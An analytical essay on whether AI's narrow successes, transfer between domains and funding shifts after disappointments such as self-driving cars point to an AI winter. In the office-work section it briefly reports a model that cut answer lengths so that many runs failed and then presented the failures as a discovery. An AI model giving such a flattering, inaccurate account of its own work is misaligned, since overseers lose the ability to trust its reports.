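People who call these achievements real progress may mean that they are useful in themselves, that they produce methods others can reuse, or that they are steps towards general ability. An achievement often fits only some of these descriptions. METEO was useful for decades, but left little that its makers could profitably apply to aircraft manuals. Deep Blue was of little practical use, and most of its engineering suited only chess. The Bakers' statistical methods were useful and also turned out to work on translation.

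Critics can raise the first-step fallacy only against the last meaning. Reusable methods help narrow progress continue because they make new tasks easier to start.

### The AI effect

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting a task as AI once machines can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." For example, most people who dictate a message to a phone don't think of it as an achievement of AI.

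The effect makes AI's record look worse than it is. Suppose researchers take up twenty problems and solve eight of them in fifteen years. If people then refer to those eight as search, route planning or character recognition, only the twelve unsolved problems are still called AI. The researchers solved 40% of the problems, but someone who looks only at what is still called AI will think they solved none. Spending is relabelled too, as it was when expert-system rules moved into databases. A telephone company that improves its speech recogniser, for example, may record the cost as telecommunications.

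The relabelling is partly reasonable. Before Deep Blue, many people thought a machine would need something like human intelligence to play chess at that level. Once they learned that it did not, it made sense for them to stop treating chess as a test of intelligence. The opposite bias can arise when investors are keen on AI and companies apply the name to ordinary statistics, which exaggerates both the field's progress and its funding.

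### Could many specialists add up to general ability?

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI could become broadly capable without anyone building a single machine that does everything. He imagined a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. When a customer had a task that no existing service could do, some of these services would gather data, then train and test a new specialised service for it.

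An economy works in a similar way. Nobody knows how to make every part of an airliner, but thousands of specialist firms make airliners together. If Drexler is right, the collection as a whole could have general ability while each part stayed fairly narrow, and narrow progress could continue for a very long time.

A defender of premise 2 can reply that most of the difficulty is now in the services that develop other services. A program that can work out what an unfamiliar task requires, find suitable data and notice when the result is wrong already has a good deal of general ability. Somebody or something also has to divide each job into parts and make sure the parts fit together, and it was difficult even to keep thousands of rules consistent in expert systems. Drexler disputed the assumption that broad abilities had to sit in one unified agent, but he did not deny that the collection of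 services would need them. His view therefore conflicts with premise 2 less than it first appears to.

Many AI products today look like specialised services, but a lot of them send different instructions to the same general-purpose model.

### Did general methods take over in the end?

The critic's best reply is that speech and translation are no longer examples of specialised success. Six of the ten most accurate English speech systems listed by Srivastav and colleagues combine a component that processes sound with a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. General-purpose language models are also among the best translators. Pierce might see this as support for his view that the machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, since many of the best systems now contain something close to it.

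The reply is partly right, but "general" can describe a method or an ability. Deep neural networks are a general method because engineers can train them on almost anything, but a network trained only on recordings and transcripts is still a narrow system. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced one part of a speech recogniser with such a network and cut its errors by about a third. The new method did the same narrow job, so the improvement doesn't support the claim that progress required general ability.

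Specialised systems have also kept up with general-purpose models so far. The most accurate system on the English leaderboard does not use a pretrained language model. When the chipmaker NVIDIA extended one of its English recognisers to 25 languages, its English error rate rose only slightly, from 6.05% to 6.32%. In *微软最强转录 AI 模型*, 杨 (2026) reports Microsoft's own comparison on a multilingual test, where its specialised model had an error rate of 5.2% and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro had 5.3% to 5.8%. By December, Microsoft had a new specialised model with an error rate of 4.5%, according to IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026). General-purpose models have nearly caught up with these systems, but the field had not stalled before they did.

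At least some narrow work has also contributed to broader ability. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper whose main experiments were on translation. Speech researchers had been training programs to predict the next word since the 1970s, and language models learn mainly by doing the same thing on a far larger scale. However, funders had no reliable way of knowing in advance which narrow work would lead to broader ability.

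The timing supports the critic more. Useful dictation on a personal computer came 28 years after Pierce's letter, and none of the early sponsors funded the work throughout. Bell Labs paused its research, DARPA stopped its funding for about eight years, and Exxon bought into the business and then gave up. Progress continued because another sponsor was usually willing to pay.

General-purpose models may still replace most specialists, simply because they are cheaper. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, point out that the cost of training one general model can be spread over many uses. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and $100,000 to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs $2 million per task. The general model is cheaper once there are more than

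1,000,000,000 / (2,000,000 − 100,000) ≈ 526 tasks.

A specialised system could still be worth having where a slightly better answer is very valuable, as in weather forecasting. Elsewhere, specialised work would end because customers had found something cheaper, and they would move their spending to another part of AI rather than out of the field.

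## Does progress in one domain now carry over to others?

A single general-purpose model can now transcribe a meeting, translate the minutes and write the software that files them. The first half of premise 1, that AI's successes are narrow, therefore looks out of date. The second half, that success at one task brings little ability at others, could still be true. A model might do a thousand tasks because its developers trained it on each one, even if training on one task did little to improve its performance on the others.

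### How one model comes to do many tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage they call pre-training. The text includes recipes, court judgments, computer programs and detective novels. The model has to keep track of the clues to predict the word after "the murderer was", and it has to multiply to predict what follows "17 × 6 =". One network does all of this, so reusing parts improves its predictions. A mechanism for working out who "she" refers to, for example, helps with a novel, a witness statement and an email.

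Developers then train the model further for particular uses. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This is easiest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, compared pre-training with reinforcement learning in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that more pre-training makes a model better at everything, "more or less uniformly", whereas with reinforcement learning somebody has to choose the tasks. Patel suggested that even pre-training may involve less transfer than it seems to, because the training data is so large that it already contains practice at nearly everything.

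The best-known argument for broad methods is Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit more computing power had proved by far the most effective. Researchers usually assume that their computing power will stay fixed, in which case it makes sense to build in what human experts know. But if the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same budget buys about a hundred times as much after ten years, and methods that can use the extra computing overtake those that can't.

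Sutton's examples include Go, speech recognition, computer vision and chess. He recalls that most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by deep search instead. Lighthill had been right that faster machines let a program look only a few steps further ahead, but in chess those few steps made programs much stronger.

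But a general method can produce a narrow system like Deep Blue, so someone can accept the bitter lesson and still doubt that improving a system at one task improves it at others.

### Training on mathematics alone

The cleanest way to look for transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download, using only mathematics problems. They trained some copies by imitation, to reproduce a larger model's correct worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its own final answer was right.

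The table gives some of the scores, in per cent. The imitation column is for the copy that did better at mathematics.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
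| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both copies learned the mathematics, but the imitating copy got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the copy trained by reinforcement improved on all twelve tests. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 other models, where training method predicted transfer better than model size did. Their explanation is that imitation disturbs the network more, because it pushes the model towards somebody else's wording throughout, whereas reinforcement mostly makes some of the model's own answers more likely.

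They also calculate an index of transfer, which divides the average relative gain in other subjects by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement copy, the index is about 80% on the other reasoning tests. Most of that comes from the planning test, where the score rose by more than 500%. No score on the other three tests rose by as much as 40%, and without the planning test the index would be about 15%. The imitating copies gained just as much on planning, so the original model may have been failing at something simple there, such as giving its answers in the expected form.

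A later experiment had the same problem. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers trained a small model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, and its score on 500 standard mathematics problems rose from 13% to 65%. But the untrained model scored 13% largely because it ignored the required answer format. Imitation training, which taught it the format, raised the score to 55%. The last ten points came from reinforcement learning and are the better evidence of transfer.

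The amount of transfer also depends on the subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a model reached about 97% on a logic test after training on logic problems, but levelled off at roughly 30% after training on mathematics or science. The paper suggests this is because pre-training included few such logic problems, so training on other subjects had little to build on.

Training a model in one subject can also make it worse at others. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles by 13.35% but reduced it on coding by 3.23%. Training on mathematics and puzzles together reduced coding performance by 22.56%. Adding coding problems to the mixture prevented this drop, but that isn't transfer, because the model was then being trained on coding directly.

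*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) may contain the most interesting result for the argument about winters. Models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. But training with an automatic answer-checker brought only limited gains on open-ended requests, whatever problems the researchers used. The limited gains partly support Mukunda's suspicion that success where answers are clearly right or wrong will not spread to the rest of life. The paper also suggests that training on chat requests could get round this problem, provided the scoring model has good enough judgement.

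These experiments mostly used small models. The leading companies train much larger ones on many subjects at once and rarely publish what happens when they leave a subject out, so outsiders can't tell how much transfer occurs in the products people buy.

### When benchmark scores rise together

Researchers can still ask whether a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In outline, each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

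1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A final step converts the capabilities to a more convenient scale.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, but one has a difficulty of 1 and the other of 3. A model with a capability of 2 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If its capability rises to 3, it should score 88% and 50%. A single number, capability, accounts for both improvements, which is why statisticians call it a common factor. It also lets Epoch compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

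A common factor is not enough to show why the scores rise together. AI companies use more data and computing power each year and train their models for many popular benchmarks at once, so scores in unrelated subjects would rise together even with no transfer. The index also leaves out any ability that has no benchmark. Because the formula gives each model only one capability value, finding out whether progress is uneven means looking at how models' scores differ from the formula's predictions.

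In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee split the index by subject. In figures that Epoch has since revised, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two subjects was larger than its four-point overall lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

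Kan, Megalaa and colleagues found something similar in November (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026), using 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. A common factor probably describes several years of progress better than it describes the differences between today's best models.

### How long a task can a model finish?

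METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a human professional needs to complete it. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On software and research tasks, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. METR's January 2026 update gave the same doubling time.

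METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons outside software have grown in a similar way but from very different levels. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks. If the horizon in one field were a hundredth of that in software, the field would be between six and seven doublings behind, or just under four years. It would still be progressing, but its customers would have to wait until about 2030 for what software companies have now.

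The individual estimates are less certain than the smooth trend suggests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. A success rate measured on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

A lagging field can also catch up quickly. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that the best systems completed little more than 40% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, although a typical task took a person under two minutes. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version. But OpenAI sells Astra partly on its ability to use a computer, so it presumably trained the model for this. One would expect a company that fills gaps one at a time to catch up quickly.

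### Ordinary office work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in eight hours than to what an experienced colleague could. Epoch looked at this difference directly by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

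A model that meets 65% of the requirements can complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others. It meets all ten only about 1% of the time, compared with about 60% if the probability were 0.95. A manager might therefore see almost no usable work for years and then suddenly see a great deal. Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

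In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. These included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped the ECI. Epoch is one small research organisation, and a firm with more routine work might well get better results.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real paid freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited a best result of 2.5% of projects automated. That comparison included GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about current models. A more recent test, ORGWorld, simulates nine-hour workdays in which models' duties change and they must follow company rules. In December, EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days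 and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

### A language model in a robot's body

Robots are a stronger test of transfer because text provides little direct practice at moving an arm. Engineers usually teach robots one skill at a time. An expert explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that someone remotely operates the robot through the same task hundreds of times. Engineers then train a model on the recordings.

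GPT-6 Astra seems to have acquired some ability to control robots along with its other skills. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the model's computer use and three-dimensional modelling when it released Astra in September. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and after five attempts it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. This looks like transfer from spatial reasoning to movement. However, Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has rebuilt its robotics laboratory, so the model may also have had some relevant training.

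In November, a more systematic test followed in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

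GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. The models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

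One possible explanation is that a robot can work out a melody or a sum in words or code before it moves, whereas a damp shirt changes shape when the robot picks it up. A similar division appeared in October on the robot benchmark RoboColiseum. According to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general-purpose models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but held it too awkwardly to lift it until somebody told it to use the handles.

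Engineers can avoid this weakness by combining the two kinds of system. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) let GPT Astra direct a real humanoid in a kitchen it had not seen before. The robot tidied up and fetched some medicine. Astra, a general-purpose model, decided what to do, but it chose from ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers, which still depended on specialised engineering.

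### Unfamiliar problems

François Chollet distinguished skill from the ability to acquire new skills, and devised a series of tests called ARC-AGI to measure that ability. The first version consisted of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the aim.

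GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. MindStudio notes that Astra could carry its reasoning over from one step to the next, whereas the older models in OpenAI's comparison worked under less favourable conditions. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, though Astra still solved nearly everything. ARC Prize called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence.

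Sceptics can no longer cite ARC-AGI as evidence that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. But GPT-6 Astra also misread its own mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment. Working out the rules of a small game and noticing that one's experiment has gone wrong look like related abilities, though Astra was evidently much better at the first.

Sutskever's remarks to Patel offer one explanation for this kind of unevenness. He said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that companies, without quite intending to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests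 they want to do well on.

Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning, because evolution could explain only part of the difference. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, perhaps because our ancestors spent millions of years seeing and moving. But people also learn algebra and programming from relatively little practice, and evolution cannot have prepared them for those.

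These remarks are more than a year old, and the models he was describing could not have done what Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. But the newer results do not refute him, because a high score doesn't show how much practice a model needed to reach it. The transfer studies address his point more directly and fit it fairly well. For example, the model that levelled off at about 30% in logic after training on mathematics reached 97% only by practising logic.

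### Would a paying user notice?

Training a model on many skills, one at a time, works as well as transfer for any task the developers have covered. A clinic that wants its letters typed does not care whether the model learned from novels or from practice letters. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) judged in November that Fable 5.2 was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He added that its remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors. Customers may therefore have trouble predicting which tasks are covered.

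Whether skills transfer matters more to customers with unusual work. A small shipping firm with its own booking system gets better service from each new model if they do, but otherwise has to wait until a developer thinks its problem is worth training for, which may never happen. Kan and colleagues left government and property out of their benchmark because they expect AI's effects to become more concentrated in the fields where the best models are most valuable. Developers who reason the same way will train for those fields first.

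The shipping firm could train a model on its own records, but the model might lose other abilities. In an experiment by Huan and colleagues, training a model to imitate correct solutions to mathematics problems cut its score for following instructions from 69% to 42%. If the firm checked only whether its model had learned to take bookings, it might not discover such losses until later.

A model that learns slowly can still be worth training if many people use the result. Suppose a person needs 10 hours to learn a new accounting package and a model needs the equivalent of 10,000. If 100,000 accountants would otherwise have to learn the package, they would spend a million hours in total, a hundred times as many as the model. But if only one firm's 20 employees use it, they would spend 200 hours, a fiftieth as many as the model. Poor generalisation could therefore disappoint many small customers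 while the largest markets remain profitable.

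## What happens to funding when one line of AI work disappoints?

According to premise 4, if AI disappoints customers in one market, money will leave the whole field, including the parts that work. Self-driving cars are the best recent test of this. Critics said in 2018 that a failure there could bring on an AI winter, and companies then missed nearly every date they had announced for the cars.

### The warnings of 2018

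Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* lists some of the dates predicted for self-driving cars. Elon Musk of Tesla said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Mitchell quotes a bolder forecast, published by Business Insider in 2016, of "10 million self-driving cars" by 2020.

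In *Deep Learning*, Marcus feared that driverless cars might set off a downturn across AI if they proved unsafe once deployed in large numbers or fell short of full autonomy "after many promises".

Filip Piekniewski, a computer-vision researcher, was more confident. In a blog post that VentureBeat (2018) republished, he wrote that he was "pretty positive" a winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", though he said nobody could predict the date. He called self-driving "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation. Test cars with Nvidia's system could not drive ten miles in California without a person taking over, and in Arizona an Uber car had killed a pedestrian after spending several seconds trying to classify what was in front of it.

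Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, explained on a podcast why the dates looked wrong. For cars to be safe enough by the early 2020s, the number of times a safety driver had to step in would need to fall by more than 60% every year. Popular Science put the actual improvement at about 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. Four years of 60% cuts would leave about one intervention for every 40 at the start. At 20% a year, the same reduction would take about 16 years.

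### What happened to the cars

Moore was right about the dates. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the startup developing their self-driving system, in 2022. General Motors' Cruise began charging passengers in San Francisco in June of that year, about three years late. Cruise lost more than $10 billion in total, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024.

Investors withdrew as well. According to Huxiu, self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and only $1.7 billion in 2023 (in 2025 dollars), a fall of 85%. For anyone working in the sector, this was as bad as the winter Marcus and Piekniewski had described.

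But the money came back. Self-driving companies raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, well above the 2021 figure. Most of this went to one company. Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion investment round in February, and Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) says that $13 billion of it was due to come from Alphabet, Waymo's own parent. If Huxiu counted the whole round, everyone else put roughly $6 billion into the sector, a little over half of the 2021 total. (The comparison is slightly unfair, since some of the 2021 money presumably came from parent companies too.)

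Waymo now runs a substantial business. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been. In February it was giving over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and it has since expanded to 14 cities. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

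Hubbard also found that Waymo drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger. Each paid mile therefore has to cover the cost of almost two. Octus' *Waymo seeking up to 3b from private lenders to fuel growth* describes the company as losing money even before interest, tax and the declining value of its cars. So investors returned before the business was profitable.

Waymo's fleet is also tiny compared with old forecasts. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts it at roughly 4,000 cars, while Business Insider expected about 10 million self-driving cars by 2020.

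Waymo's software only drives cars, and it regained its funding without becoming more general, once it could carry paying passengers safely. However, Waymo started in 2009 and has had one of the world's richest companies behind it. Argo AI's backers, Ford and Volkswagen, withdrew their funding sooner. A narrow system may need well over a decade of support before it earns anything.

### Did the rest of AI suffer?

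Private investment in AI worldwide fell 28%, from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion in 2023, according to the Stanford AI Index, an annual collection of statistics quoted by Huxiu. American consumer prices rose by about 12% between those years, so the real fall was nearer 36% if the Index does not adjust for inflation. This downturn was serious but smaller than a funding collapse, and by 2025 investment had reached $344.7 billion, more than three times the 2023 figure.

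Self-driving was too small to have caused much of the fall directly. It received between 6% and 8% of private AI investment in 2021, depending on the adjustment for inflation, and the decline in its funding accounts for about a fifth of the drop in the total. The rest could in principle be contagion, with investors who had lost money on cars becoming wary of AI in general. Huxiu offers a more ordinary explanation. Interest rates rose, technology shares fell, and investors lost their enthusiasm for SPACs, shell companies that raise money on the stock market to merge with a startup. Those changes hurt many young technology companies, whatever they made.

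Marcus said only that the whole field "could" suffer, so the outcome doesn't refute him. But the companies failed to deliver full autonomy after many promises, which met one of his two conditions, and the lasting downturn didn't follow.

Luck may have helped, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, just as investors were losing interest in self-driving cars. Companies building the most advanced general-purpose models, which Huxiu calls frontier-model companies, raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $18 billion in 2023. Without them, the real fall in funding from 2021 to 2023 would have been about 47%, very close to the threshold for a collapse. That overstates their importance a little, because some of the $18 billion would presumably have gone to other AI companies if language models had not existed. Still, the field might have come much closer to a winter if nothing new had excited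 investors.

Piekniewski argued that deep learning did not scale, because image classifiers had stopped improving much when researchers gave them more computing power. He had some evidence for this in vision, but the same general method scaled very well when researchers applied it to large amounts of text, which few investors were thinking about in 2018. An observer can be right about a method's most prominent application and still miss where the money will go next.

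### Fifteen waves of enthusiasm

Self-driving is only one case. Beating, a Chinese media research team, compiled the data behind the Huxiu article to find out what usually happens after a wave of enthusiasm ends. It identified fifteen waves since 1956, including expert systems, computer vision and humanoid robots, and collected records of 914 companies and 1,742 funding rounds and valuations.

The team could compare a wave's funding with the previous year's in 84 cases. Funding fell by more than half in 14 of them, or one in six. Computer vision funding peaked in 2020 and fell 67% over the next two years. Medical AI funding peaked in 2021 and then fell 75%. Companies selling AI for routine office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 and then averaged less than $0.7 billion a year, a fall of 86%.

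After 2013, the field's total funding never fell by more than 22% in a year. The team concluded that since the late 1980s investors have moved their money to other lines of AI work instead of leaving the field.

Funding sometimes returns to a line of AI work that investors had abandoned. AI chip companies raised $0.9 billion in 2023 and $15.4 billion in 2026, and funding for AI drug discovery rose from $0.1 billion in 2022 to $8.9 billion. But the money tends to return to fewer companies. Cruise, the best-funded self-driving company between 2016 and 2021, took 23% of the sector's funding in those years, whereas Waymo took 68% between 2024 and 2026. A sector's recovery therefore does little for most of the people who lost their jobs when it collapsed.

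Many of those people stayed in AI. Among the founders of Chinese companies that make AI-controlled robots, 29% had come from a company in the previous wave, most often a self-driving company. Engineers who leave a failed self-driving company to build these robots may have lost interest in cars, but not in AI.

### How far to trust the study

A count of large yearly falls can exaggerate how often investors lose interest, because companies raise money in large, infrequent rounds. If Waymo raises nothing in 2027 and everyone else raises as much as before, self-driving funding will fall by about 85%, even if nothing has gone wrong. The falls the team measured over two years are better evidence.

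Changing labels can also make companies appear to switch from one line of AI work to another. A company that sold "enterprise AI" in 2021 and "generative AI" in 2024 may have been selling much the same product, so some of the apparent movement could be relabelling.

The team looked for important companies in industry rankings, stock-exchange listings, research reports and lists of failed startups. Leaving out small companies probably affects the totals only slightly, since famous ones raise most of the money. But a line of work that never produced a famous company would not appear as a wave, so we can't use the study to estimate how often a line of work ends unnoticed and never revives.

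It also covers only private money. Governments made the cuts that researchers remember from the 1970s, and a government agency has less reason than a technology investor to look for another AI project. Even for private money, the total depends heavily on which funds are counted. The AI Index puts China's share of worldwide investment in 2025 at 3.6%, or about $12 billion. The Chinese data company IT Juzi counted about 150 billion yuan, or $21 billion. The team attributes the gap mainly to state-backed funds that the AI Index leaves out.

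Checking only that funding never fell by half in a single year can also miss a collapse spread over several years. Three successive falls of 22% would reduce funding by 53%, which is a collapse by the definition used here. The AI Index figures show no such gradual collapse, since the total was rising strongly again by 2025. But they contain only one real downturn, and a single recovery is weak evidence for a general law.

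### Broken promises

The team also collected 239 public promises that named a year, and says that people kept about 10% of them on time. But its counts add up to only 124 promises: 13 kept on time, 5 kept late, 17 partly kept and 89 unmet. Thirteen is about 10% of 124 but only 5% of 239.

The article doesn't explain the missing 115. They may be promises whose dates have not yet arrived, in which case 124 is the right denominator and 10% is correct. The sample is also lopsided, because Musk alone made 78 of the promises, and people are more likely to remember a spectacular failure than a modest target that somebody met.

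The team found 95 promises about self-driving, of which companies had fulfilled 6. Even if half were not yet due, this would be a very poor record.

Companies kept missing their promised dates throughout the past decade, yet total private investment in AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. This makes it harder to believe that broken promises are enough to cause an AI winter. Investors may discount such promises, or they may expect one success to pay for many failures, just as a venture capitalist who backs twenty startups usually expects most of them to fail.

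### A model of linked technologies

Failures might spread more easily if the technologies depend on each other. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) study this in *Toward a new AI winter?* with a mathematical model in which each technology has a supply, a demand, a level of investment and a market capacity (the most demand its market can hold).

For a single technology, the model has three equations:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
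- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/capacity) − α × supply × demand
- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Supply multiplied by demand represents sales. Sales use up demand and attract investment, which later adds to supply. Demand recovers by itself, as it does when phones wear out. The letters b, c, d, r and α stand for fixed rates.

The important parameter is α, which controls how strongly sales attract investment. With the paper's other values and a capacity of 100, too little investment arrives to keep the product on sale if α is below 0.001. If α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles at a steady level of unmet demand, which is 50 when α is 0.002 and 25 when α is 0.004.

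Above 0.005, the market never settles. Good sales attract so much investment that the new supply arrives after most buyers have what they want. Sales then drop and investment dries up. Supply shrinks until demand recovers, and the cycle begins again. This can happen without an outside shock or any decline in the product.

Roman and Bertolotti then link ten technologies, each to five others on average. High demand for one technology increases the capacity of its neighbours' markets, much as better phones created a market for apps. The parameter σ sets the strength of this effect. With α at 0.001, the linked markets settle down when σ is 0.001. When σ is 0.005, they go through irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapses to zero.

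The formula for a single technology helps to explain why links are destabilising. The value of α at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to market capacity, so if links raise capacity from 100 to 500, that value falls from 0.005 to 0.001. Investors who respond to sales as they did before can then cause a boom and a bust because the market is larger.

When a few technologies are linked to most of the others, booms and busts begin at lower values of α and σ, because these hubs make the separate booms happen together. A chip that every AI company buys would be a hub, as would a general-purpose model that hundreds of other products run on.

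This is a plausible account of how too much investment could end badly, but it is less helpful on premise 4 than it first appears. Market capacity in the model never shrinks, so if one technology collapses, its neighbours' markets only grow more slowly or stop growing. The model therefore describes booms that rise and fall together better than a failure that spreads from one technology to the next.

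The model also gives each technology its own separate investment, so an investor who gives up on cars can't put the money into chatbots instead. It therefore leaves out the movement of money between technologies, which Beating found to be most common. A version that included this might be more stable.

Roman and Bertolotti chose the numbers to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to the AI industry. They compare the results by eye with trading in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that were briefly popular around 2021. They give no date for an AI winter and say one is "not inevitable".

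### When money moves and when it leaves

Self-driving had few of the links that are dangerous in the model. Chatbot companies did not need working self-driving cars, and their customers had no reason to care whether Cruise met its deadlines. Makers of expert-system shells and makers of Lisp machines were in a worse position in the 1980s because they had many customers in common.

The funder's other options matter at least as much. A venture fund that has raised money for technology has to invest it, and in 2023 language models were the obvious choice. In the late 1980s, DARPA moved to numerical computing, which took the money out of AI. The disappointment was similar in both cases, but in 2023 the money stayed in AI because the most attractive alternative was another kind of AI.

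Funders are also likely to withdraw when they have a reason to stop that applies to every AI project at once. Restrictions on American defence research had this effect around 1970, and rising interest rates had a milder version of it in 2022. Neither change had much to do with whether AI was narrow.

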